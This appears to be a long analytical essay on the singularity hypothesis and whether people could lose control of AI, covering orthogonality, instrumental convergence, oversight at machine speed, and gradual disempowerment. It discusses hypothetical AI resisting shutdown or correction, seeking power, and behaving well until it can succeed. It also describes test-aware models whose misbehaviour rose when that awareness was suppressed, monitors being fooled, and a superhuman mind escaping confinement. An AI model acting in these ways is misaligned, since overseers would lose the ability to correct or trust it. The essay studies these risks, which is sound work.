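*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect that whichever country or company first automates AI research will keep widening its lead, even if that lead is small at first.

Whether that happens depends on the type of growth. In the hyperbolic case below, a project follows Solomonoff's curve, which starts at a level of 1 and reaches infinity after four years. In the exponential case, a project doubles its level every two years. In both cases, a rival follows the same curve three months behind.

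| Leader's level | Rival's level, exponential growth | Rival's level, hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 92 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 917 | 15.7 |

With exponential growth, the rival always stays at 92% of the leader's level. On the hyperbolic curve, the rival is still below 16 when the leader's level goes to infinity. Ord thinks it more likely that growth eventually settles into a steady exponential at machine speed, a case that falls between the two. If the level then doubled every month, a three-month lead would mean an eightfold advantage for as long as the growth lasted. The rival would catch up once both approached the same ceiling, and it could catch up earlier by stealing the leader's software.

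Nobody knows whether an eightfold advantage in AI research would be enough to dominate the world. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect such an advantage to produce new weapons, missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, and cyberattacks that prevent an opponent from retaliating. These would have to work almost perfectly the first time, since a country that kept even a few nuclear missiles could still do terrible damage. The leading country would also have to build and test its weapons before its opponents noticed and attacked. GovAI warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke an international conflict.

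The dominance doctrine assumes that the winners keep control of their own AI. Humans as a whole lose control only if the AI itself holds the advantage. The view that Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine" predicts this outcome.

A balance of power among several systems with similar abilities might prevent any one of them from taking over, but it would not necessarily protect people. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria, each wary of the others growing stronger, kept the balance by dividing Poland among themselves. Machines with different goals might make a similar bargain that harms people. Competition would help people most if some of the strongest systems accepted human correction and the others could neither defeat them nor win them over.

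### Goals that leave people out

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could aim to make as many paperclips as possible, and understanding how pointless this seems to people would not make it stop. In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter compare this to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. They conclude that good goals will not appear automatically as a system gets smarter, so developers have to build them in.

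In this argument, a machine can harm people without malice. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, writes that nearly all careful accounts of the singularity reject the robot uprising familiar from films and describe a risk that comes from indifference. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) gives the example of a paperclip maker, whose goal sounds harmless and which harms people only as a step towards achieving it. Similarly, engineers who flood a valley to make a reservoir have nothing against the voles that live there, but do not consider them when planning it.

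It is easier to accidentally build a system that is indifferent to people than one that hates them, because hatred requires a goal that refers to people. A developer can make a system indifferent just by giving it some other goal and forgetting to mention people.

However, the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and the argument needs a claim about what companies are likely to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk defend the claim about possibility and then rely on the stronger claim about likelihood. The objection is fair, because the thesis rules out the idea that intelligence guarantees kindness but gives no probability that a particular system will be unkind.

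*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) challenges even the modest claim. It argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If this also holds for machines, intelligence and goals are not independent. People might still be at risk, because the values that evolution ties to intelligence are survival and growth, and a machine that valued those for their own sake would have a direct reason to resist being switched off.

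### Whether most goals lead to power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means. For example, a machine built to make paperclips and one built to cure diseases would both need to stay on to achieve their goals. Money, computing power and greater ability would help both of them, and each would be more likely to achieve its current goal if it prevented anyone from changing it. A system that reasoned in this way would resist correction whatever its goal.

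Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many different agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, the usefulness of power to machines does not establish that humanity will permanently lose its power, which is the claim needed to predict that humans will lose control.

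In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the argument with mathematics. In a simplified version of their model, an agent can shut down for good or enter a building and stay in any of its three rooms. If someone assigns values to these four states at random, a room is the best one three times out of four, so most agents avoid shutting down. Turner and colleagues conjectured from such results that agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

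Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states in which an agent counts sheep forever. If there are 97 of these and three rooms, the best state is in Dreamland 97 times out of 100. Developers could then make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If that seems absurd because an intelligent agent would see that the ways of counting sheep are all much alike, we can also infer little from the number of states about whether it would avoid shutdown.

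Thorstad also objects to treating values as random. He would rate helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives an agent that prefers robbery, but this does not mean he could easily have become such an agent. Neither his upbringing nor the training of an AI system assigns values at random.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the claim. It models agents as maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In this model, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of outcomes or gambles. If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, the agent never does worse by taking it, whatever its goals. This applies to staying alive and to gathering free information, which the agent can always ignore.

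Most real choices involve trade-offs, though. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. The table gives each agent's chance of a result it likes.

| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Raises one outcome to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with anything except one disaster | 100% | 92% |
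| Happy with only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

The two agents choose differently, so no single ranking of the options by power predicts both choices. An observer who does not know an agent's goals often cannot tell which option it will choose.

Tarsney's result is much more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents in his model would find that tempting unless they already expected a very good outcome without it or seeking it required a very large sacrifice. He thinks convergence may have little predictive value in a world where many powers compete and none can hope to dominate. The singularity hypothesis therefore bears on whether machines would seek power. If hyperbolic growth put a decisive advantage within a system's reach, the system would have a reason to seize control that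 it would lack in a more balanced world.

This still leaves open what goals real systems will have. Tarsney does not argue that they will be random, and he allows that training might produce systems that reliably dislike seeking power. But training sometimes goes wrong. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for medical trials in order to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

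A model's right answer shows that it can identify what people consider right, but it might act differently when the choice is real, or it might recognise the question as a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal activity detected awareness of being tested in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned this in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed that internal signal, bad behaviour increased modestly. These results weaken Thorstad's example but do not support the prediction of a takeover, because none of them involves a system trying to disempower humanity. The risk would still be serious if the first system able to take over had even a moderate chance of seeking power, a point Tarsney makes about a chance of one in two.

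### Two meanings of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the singularity premise and the orthogonality thesis separately but deny that the two can be combined. Their singularity premise already includes the claim that superintelligent AI would be out of human control, and they dispute the conclusion that it could destroy humanity. Their objection also matters for control, because a machine that thought carefully about its goals might decide to accept correction.

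Müller and Cannon argue that the word "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. In the singularity premise, it means what they call general intelligence. A superintelligence in this sense is better than people at practically all kinds of thinking, including thinking about which goals are worth having. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is only the ability to achieve a given goal, which they call instrumental intelligence. If each premise is true only in its own sense of the word, the conclusion does not follow.

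Müller and Cannon say that using the instrumental sense in both premises does not solve the problem. A Go program is already superhuman at achieving its goal, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could bribe its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could reason that broadly would not also consider whether winning at Go matters. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

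The best answer is that the system could question whether its goal matters and still keep it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that a system needs some standard for comparing goals, and its current goal is the standard it has. A paperclip maker deciding whether to protect ecosystems instead would work out which choice leads to more paperclips, so it would nearly always keep its goal. It could understand that killing people causes suffering without giving that fact any weight in its decision. The general in Müller and Cannon's own example also relies on an existing goal, reconsidering the battle in order to win the war.

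Häggström describes one case in which the paperclip maker would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker agrees, the more powerful AI promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Changing its goal would then lead to more paperclips than keeping it. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Häggström use such cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) to argue against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. The cases don't refute a weaker version, which holds that each combination is possible in at least one environment.

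Reflection alone would change the machine's goal if three disputed claims about ethics were all true: that there are objective moral facts, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them would make it act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true, but admits that his answer to Müller and Cannon is slightly circular because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal. Even if all three claims were true, a machine that acted on the moral facts might still harm people. If maximising pleasure were right, for example, it might replace human beings with matter that experiences more pleasure per kilogram.

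Häggström's reply shows that the two premises are consistent, since a machine could think about anything and still judge everything by one fixed goal. It does not show that real systems will have such a goal. People mostly don't have one, and language models learn from what people write, so their aims may also be a changeable mixture. That could make them easier to correct or just harder to predict.

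### Oversight at machine speed

Even if a system's goals were badly wrong, people might notice and correct them. The argument from speed is that people would have less and less chance to do so, because they need time to check.

Suppose an AI company has ten reviewers who each read 50 pages of work a day. Its AI agents produce 1,000 pages a day at first, and their output doubles every six months.

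| Time | Pages a day | Share the ten can read | Reviewers needed to read half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 50% | 10 |
| 1 year | 4,000 | 12.5% | 40 |
| 2 years | 16,000 | 3.1% | 160 |
| 3 years | 64,000 | 0.8% | 640 |

The reviewers are as careful after three years as they were at the start, but more than 99% of the work now goes unread.

Lermen estimates how much of the agents' output researchers could read at a leading company that runs 10,000 agents. If each agent produces about 1,000 tokens (pieces of text about a word long) per second, together they produce about a trillion a day. A thousand researchers who each read 250 words a minute for forty hours a week can read about 100 million words a day, so the agents produce about 10,000 times what the researchers can read. If the number of agents grows in line with the world's AI computing power, which has been doubling every seven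 months, that ratio reaches about a million by 2030.

The estimate is rough, and it overstates the problem if most of the output is working notes that nobody needs to read. Managers have never read everything their staff write, and people can also check samples. In the third year of the example above, reviewers have little chance of seeing a fault that appears on one page, but if it appears on 500 of the 64,000 pages, they will see at least one of those pages on 98% of days. Sampling therefore works quite well against frequent faults that people can recognise, but badly against a rare act of sabotage, and one such act might disable the monitoring.

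Other AI systems could read the output and report anything suspicious, and many developers already use monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Lermen doubts that this will be enough. Models do not always write down the reasoning they use, and some new designs do part of their reasoning in a form that people cannot read. AI researchers working to improve efficiency might adopt those designs themselves. People also stop double-checking once an automated system has been right a few times. Above all, somebody has to make sure that the monitor is trustworthy, which is an unsolved problem in alignment.

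The danger is greatest if a system becomes able to stop people from replacing it before anyone finds a fault in it. Until then, developers can pause it, retrain it or go back to an earlier version.

### Whether safety research would speed up too

Automated researchers could also work on safety. If they sped up safety research as much as other AI research, an intelligence explosion would not put safety further behind, except in work that depends on human time. But suppose ten years of safety research without automation would be enough to control the systems that ten years of other AI research would produce. If automation makes other AI research ten times faster and safety research four times faster, those systems arrive after one year, with only four years' worth of safety research done.

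Lermen expects such a gap because progress in capability is easier to measure. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a model cannot easily fake a high score in mathematics. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to score, and a model can behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Safety researchers also have to settle conceptual questions, such as what a system should do when the people in charge of it give conflicting instructions.

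AI agents already do some safety research. Lermen cites a 2026 report by Wen and colleagues on Anthropic systems that run thousands of alignment-research agents in parallel. The agents propose and refine ideas on weak-to-strong supervision, the open problem of how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model.

So a company can put many agents to work on a safety problem that researchers have already chosen. It is a separate question whether agents could choose the right problems themselves, or tell a sound answer from a merely convincing one. Some parts of safety research do have benchmarks. One in interpretability, the study of how models work inside, is meant to score methods by testing them on a small model.

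If automation helps most where results are easy to score, people will still have to decide which problems matter and whether the answers are right. That judgement could become a bottleneck for safety research just as capability research speeds up. Machines might take over the judging too, but people would then have to rely on machines to judge whether machines are safe, which is what safety research is meant to establish.

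### Slowing the explosion down

The premise that people cannot fix the problem in time assumes they will let the intelligence explosion run at full speed. In September 2026, Alan Chan and his co-authors at GovAI and elsewhere proposed that governments prepare to slow it down. They want auditors embedded in the leading AI companies, and reports from those companies on how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. They also suggest a limit on how fast capabilities grow, a way to shut down dangerous experiments, and isolated computer networks for AI research.

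A speed limit would directly address the argument from speed. In the example with ten reviewers, a company that increased its agents' output only as fast as its checking would keep the share of checked work at 50%. The limit would also give safety researchers more time before each new generation of systems.

Regulators would need a reliable measure of capability to enforce a limit. If they allowed the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise by 14 points a year, its earlier pace, they would have to tell a real violation from an unusually good model. A company could also avoid the limit by keeping its best systems unreleased. Auditors inside the company could see those systems, which is one reason to combine the two proposals. But the auditors would still have to know which measurements to trust, and METR already finds the strongest models hard to measure.

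The more serious doubt is whether rivals would comply. Vinge thought that no country would hold back, because each would fear that another would reach superintelligence first. The hyperbolic example shows why that fear could be reasonable: a project that paused for three months while its competitor continued might never catch up. Each side could refuse to slow down first even if it would prefer that everyone slow down.

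The strength of this incentive depends on what the rivals expect from winning. A government that believes the dominance doctrine sees a chance of lasting supremacy, so it has a strong reason to cheat and to suspect others of cheating. But a government that expects superintelligence to escape its makers' control sees nothing to gain by building it first. Agreement therefore becomes more likely if leaders begin to doubt that they could control what they built, and evidence of failures inside AI companies might persuade them.

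They would also need a way to check on one another, which would be hardest if the explosion depended only on better software. Chan and his co-authors recommend developing verification methods in advance, along with international agreements that would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind. If capabilities were doubling every few months by the time negotiations began, the systems the negotiators wanted to limit might be obsolete before anyone signed an agreement.

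## Whether control could be lost without an explosion

A speed limit on AI progress would help only if the danger comes from speed. If people could also lose control while machines improved slowly, refuting the singularity hypothesis would not refute the prediction that they will lose control. There are four possible combinations: an explosion with loss of control, an explosion without it, loss of control without an explosion, and neither.

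| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI software becomes a million times more efficient in three years. The systems accept correction, and their developers halt them twice to fix faults. | A system that has redesigned itself for months disables its monitoring and spreads to computers its developers cannot reach. |
| No explosion | AI improves a little each year. Banks and hospitals rely on it, but work without it for one week a year to make sure they still can. | AI improves a little each year. After forty years nobody can run the power grid, the courts or the army without it, and attempts to change its aims fail. |

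The last scenario is close to the one in Butler's letter. If something like it is likely, the prediction does not need the hypothesis.

### A weaker version of the hypothesis

Some cases fall between a full explosion and none. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. Both concern rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, but the weak version requires less growth. They claim that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, with much better supporting arguments and weaker objections. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, takes a similar position. It calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but describes it as credible that self-improvement could quickly change models' abilities in ways that matter for safety.

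The weak version is easier to defend. Thorstad's objections mostly concern growth that has to last through many doublings, and a short burst of progress could end before diminishing returns or physical limits had much effect. In Eth and Davidson's example of slowing growth, software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months.

Whether such a burst would be nearly as worrying depends on how people might lose control. If the output of AI agents grew thirtyfold, ten reviewers who could previously read half of it could read less than 2%, with only ten months to prepare. But on Forethought's figures, a thirtyfold gain is only about half the jump in ability from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That might be enough to overwhelm human oversight, but it is unlikely to produce a machine that can defeat every army. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's claim is therefore more convincing if control is lost because oversight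 fails than if one system comes to dominate the world, as in the Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument.

The less growth a version of the hypothesis requires, the more its prediction of lost control depends on premises about the machines' goals and human oversight. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That might already count as a mild version of rapid progress caused by AI, yet the leading companies can still stop and retrain their models.

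### Power-seeking with ordinary abilities

In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made one of the most detailed arguments for loss of control that do not depend on an explosion. The argument is about systems that can make and carry out plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Carlsmith divided it into steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps were true.

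| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
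| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

None of these steps says how fast machine intelligence grows. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%.

Thorstad notes that Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" with more mundane abilities, such as hacking, raising money, coordinating, influencing people and getting access to weapons. He objects that Carlsmith does not argue at length that these would be enough to disempower humanity permanently. The result is very sensitive to that step. If its probability were 4% instead of 40%, the cumulative probability up to and including that step would be about 0.5%.

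Slow progress would probably make that step less likely, because developers could learn from early failures. If they caught a system stealing money, for example, they would know what to fix. Slow progress would help less if systems behaved well until they had a good chance of succeeding, or if companies kept deploying faulty systems for profit.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, argued in a 2018 essay that takeoff would probably be gradual. He meant that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. His main reason was that many people are trying to build useful AI, so companies will already be using systems that are good at AI research before anyone builds one that is excellent at it.

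Christiano's scenario is gradual only in a relative sense. An economy that doubles in four years grows 19% a year, about six times the usual rate for the world economy. Growth also speeds up in his scenario, so it is better described as an explosion with a long and visible beginning, but without the sudden leap that would put one system far ahead of all the others.

In a 2019 essay, Christiano described two ways in which people could lose control, neither of which requires accelerating growth. In one, people train machines to meet targets that are easy to measure. A police department's AI might reduce the number of reported crimes by discouraging victims from reporting them. If the same thing happened in companies and governments, the figures would keep improving while people became less able to tell what was going wrong or change it.

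In the other scenario, some systems behave well because good behaviour brings them influence. People give them more responsibility until a war or another shock causes many of them to fail or turn against their operators at the same time. By then, so much depends on the machines that switching them off would be a disaster too.

### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control even if every AI system did what its operator asked. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need human work and thought to function. That need forces even a cruel government to keep some people fed and loyal, but AI could remove it.

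In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI works better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff will lose business to firms that do not. The change could begin before AI can do the work, because workers and employers have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over. Wages might also be a misleading guide, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

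People could lose economic influence even as they get richer. Suppose people receive all income at first, and their income then grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After thirty years they are about 80% richer, but their share of income has fallen to about 10%. After sixty years it is about 1%. Both growth rates stay constant, so there is no explosion.

Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if machines outbid people for land, energy and materials until people can no longer afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and unmet basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

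Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them, and the same might happen in a state that lived on taxes from AI companies. If its police and soldiers were machines, it would also no longer have to worry about them refusing an order to put down a protest.

Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it usually disappeared with them. If AI systems could spread and develop ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive however much harm it did to people.

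Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to repair another can shift the problem rather than solve it. If a government replaces lost wages with a basic income, people can buy food again, but they now depend for their income on a government that no longer depends on taxes from their work.

The comparison with oil states supports only a tendency, since Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state needs less money from its citizens. But Norway still needs people to staff its ministries and police, so its example does not show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

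Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario makes the danger worse. Historically, people have organised against new technologies, and countries have adopted them at different speeds. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and fear of AI could likewise change how AI develops long before machines could take over. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by expecting a technological singularity, whether or not one arrives.

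The possibility that people would notice and resist is a serious objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default outcome. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. That would make resistance harder but would not necessarily defeat it. Timing probably matters most. A strike works only while employers need workers, so people have the most leverage early on, when they have the least reason to be alarmed. Conflict could also make matters worse, for example if governments at war gave machines more authority to react faster.

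### Power without much intelligence

A machine may not need to be as intelligent as a person to be a threat. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, argues that the real danger in stories about superintelligence is "super-power". An AI system much less intelligent than a person could threaten humanity if someone put it in charge of nuclear weapons.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, agrees that authority can have large effects without much intelligence, and uses a simulation to study how much intelligence adds. An agent searches for useful discoveries by testing one idea after another. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are useful,

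chance of picking a useful idea = β + (1 − β)r

When useful ideas are very rare, an agent with a β of 0.9 finds them almost nine times as fast as one with a β of 0.1. In a simulation, the first agent finished purely digital work 8.6 times as fast as the second, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten of the hundred possible discoveries also required slow authorisation from outside.

The ninefold limit comes from Luuk's definition of intelligence. An agent in this model cannot invent a quicker test or think of an idea that is not on the list, whereas a real superintelligence might do both. The result about authorisation is more useful. Waiting for permission takes a fast agent as long as a slow one, so it reduces the fast agent's advantage. This works only if the agent cannot get round the barrier by hacking it or persuading the person who gives permission.

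The loss of control in Kuipers's example might be temporary. People might be unable to stop an automated launch system for ten minutes, and the survivors could then dismantle it. Still, the example shows that a limit on machine intelligence would not keep people safe if they gave machines too much authority. They might do so because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a country whose people make every decision could fall behind one that lets machines decide.

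### Three hurdles for these arguments

Thorstad welcomes attempts to argue for existential risk without the singularity hypothesis, but he thinks they face three hurdles that the Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument does not.

If powerful systems emerge slowly, it is harder to see how one of them could dominate the world, because rivals have time to compete and people have time to learn and react. The near tie between the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026 supports Thorstad on this point. But Christiano's scenarios and gradual disempowerment do not require a single dominant system, because people could lose their influence to thousands of systems that belong to competing firms. Slow emergence is a bigger problem for Carlsmith's argument, because systems with different goals would have to cooperate against people, or many copies of one model would have to share the same fault.

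It is also harder to see how less capable systems could cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad points out that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of one. Hacking and financial fraud would do much less damage. This is a strong objection to predictions of extinction, but people can lose control without dying. It is difficult to show that such a loss would be permanent, because as long as machines depend on people to maintain power stations and chip factories, people can in principle withdraw their work, even if this causes great hardship. A permanent loss of control would therefore probably require much better robots, or people who were no longer able or willing to act together.

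The remaining objection is that the problem may not be urgent. If the danger is decades away, safety research on today's systems may be useless for later ones, just as methods for making rule-based programs safe would not help with neural networks. Later generations would also be richer and better informed. The pace of AI research in 2026 weakens this objection. AI systems already do about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, so systems that can seek power effectively might arrive within years and closely resemble current ones.

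Gradual disempowerment may take much longer than an explosion, but it is a different reason to act early, because later generations might have more money and knowledge but less power to change anything. It is hard to say whether this process has begun, partly because there is no agreed way to measure it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much popular content people still create. Without such figures, the case for urgency depends more on how fast AI is improving than on any measured loss of human influence.

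### What rapid growth adds

People could lose control without an explosion, but an explosion would make most of these routes more dangerous. Suppose a parliament needs three years to recognise a problem and pass a law, and people's leverage over AI systems and their owners keeps halving as institutions come to need people less. If it halves every ten years, people still have 81% of it when the law passes, but if it halves every six months, they have less than 2% and may be unable to enforce the law.

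Rapid growth would also give people less warning. When systems improve slowly, engineers can study a minor accident and fix its cause before anyone builds a much more capable system. When growth is fast, the next generation may be in use before engineers understand what went wrong. Slow change is also dangerous, however, because the change in any single year may not look bad enough to cause alarm. A visible explosion might provoke the resistance that Jedlička expects, provided people still had time to organise it.

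Fast growth also widens the gaps between rivals, which affects whether anyone could restrain a system that escaped correction. If a three-month lead gives the system an advantage of only a few per cent, people can defend themselves with machines that are nearly as capable. They have no comparable machines if growth is so fast that the same lead gives it an eightfold advantage.

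## Whether the hypothesis can support a prediction

A prediction that people will lose control after an intelligence explosion is a claim about what machines far more intelligent than people would do. Vinge, who connected the word "singularity" with such machines, thought that people could not know what such machines would do. If he was right, the singularity hypothesis gives no grounds for predicting whether people will lose control or keep it.

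### The opaque wall

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his NASA paper, wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now led to the unknowable. Yet he made several predictions about what lay behind the wall, which he could not have done if it were completely opaque. He thought, for example, that nobody could keep a superhuman mind confined. He asked readers to imagine being held by jailers who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. A prisoner could plan for five years in less than three minutes of the jailers' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. He also expected strict built-in rules to make a machine less able than its rivals, so that competition would favour machines without them.

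Robin Hanson challenged Vernor Vinge in 1998, complaining that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept people from thinking past a certain point. He argued that goldfish cannot understand people because they lack abstract thought, which people have, so people might understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own.

Finney (1998) continued the debate on a mailing list, arguing that even insects get something right about people. A butterfly flees from large animals, including people, some of whom do want to catch it. Lice and cockroaches live successfully alongside humans without understanding human thought. People might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman machines. The dodo is a counterexample. It evolved on an island without large predators and did not flee from the sailors who killed it. An animal's instincts about people work only if its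 ancestors lived with something similar, and nobody has lived with superhuman machines.

Vinge then restated his view as two modest claims: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and it would bring advances that were "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. He ranked a very fast takeoff spread over many small processors as the first possible outcome, and no singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software, as the second. Hanson gave up in frustration, since Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". But the modest version removes the puzzle, because if superhuman machines are only harder to understand, people can still try to predict whether they would accept correction.

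### Losing to a stronger chess player

Yudkowsky answers the puzzle with a chess example. A beginner playing the world champion can predict that the champion will win but not which moves the champion will make, because anyone who could predict the moves would play equally well.

Suppose the beginner also plays against a machine. In every position, the beginner assigns a probability to each legal move, and the machine picks its move at random according to those probabilities. If there are twenty legal moves and the beginner has no idea which is best, each has a 5% chance. On any single turn, the beginner would assign the same probabilities to the champion's moves as to the machine's. But the beginner should expect to lose to the champion and has a fair chance against the machine, because only the champion chooses moves that lead to a win. Similarly, people might be right to expect that a superintelligence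 would succeed if it tried to stop them from switching it off, even if they couldn't guess how.

The comparison is weaker for the phrase "if it tried", because a beginner knows from the rules of chess what the champion wants, and nobody has such rules for a superintelligence's goals. Another of Yudkowsky's examples has the same limit. When a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know, he can predict that they will arrive, though not which turns they will take. In a stranger's car, he could predict only that the driver would reach some destination, and would probably stop for petrol if the tank was low. If instrumental convergence holds, power is like petrol in that agents need it whatever their goals are. Tarsney's model shows that this is a good guide to some choices but a poor guide to others.

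Greater intelligence makes a machine more likely to achieve its goals, but a forecaster cannot infer from it what those goals will be. In the extreme case of a machine that always achieves its goals, the chance that people lose control is the chance that its goals lead it to resist correction. A forecaster who puts that chance at 20% should predict a loss of control with 20% confidence, and would have no reason to change the figure if the machine were a thousand times more intelligent.

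The outcome also depends on what each side starts with. A chess champion who starts without a queen can lose to a good club player, and people would start with control of the power stations, chip factories and off switches. Chess players know from many handicap games how much skill makes up for a missing queen, but there is no comparable evidence of how much intelligence would make up for a machine's initial lack of these resources.

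### Conditional and dated predictions

"If machine intelligence explodes, people will probably lose control" is a conditional prediction, and it could be true even if no explosion ever happens. "People will lose control by 2035" is unconditional and has a date. To get from one to the other, a forecaster needs to know how likely an explosion is, and how likely people are to lose control without one:

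chance of losing control = P(explosion) × P(loss if there is one) + P(no explosion) × P(loss without one)

Suppose an intelligence explosion has a 30% chance of happening, and people would lose control in half of the cases where it happened and a tenth of the cases where it did not. The total chance of losing control is then 15% + 7%, or 22%. This forecast would fall to 10% if somebody proved that an explosion was impossible, and rise to 50% if an explosion became certain. A forecast of loss of control by a given date would be lower than 22%, since some of that probability may belong to the 2060s or later.

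Conditional predictions are safer to make because they can't be proved wrong unless their conditions are met. In the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that, with as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he thought he could have a machine of superhuman scientific ability running within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. He never got the Manhattan Project, so his prediction can't be checked.

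Such predictions are more useful when the condition may soon come true and everyone can see whether it has. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a small pilot, asking eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. With eighteen participants, the pilot is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling who is right.

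### Multiplying the premises

The argument that Yudkowsky and Bostrom build on the explosion adds five premises, from the claim that intelligence brings power to the claim that people cannot fix the problem in time. Suppose an explosion has happened, and each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, the result is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. So a person can find every premise likely and still think the conclusion is probably false.

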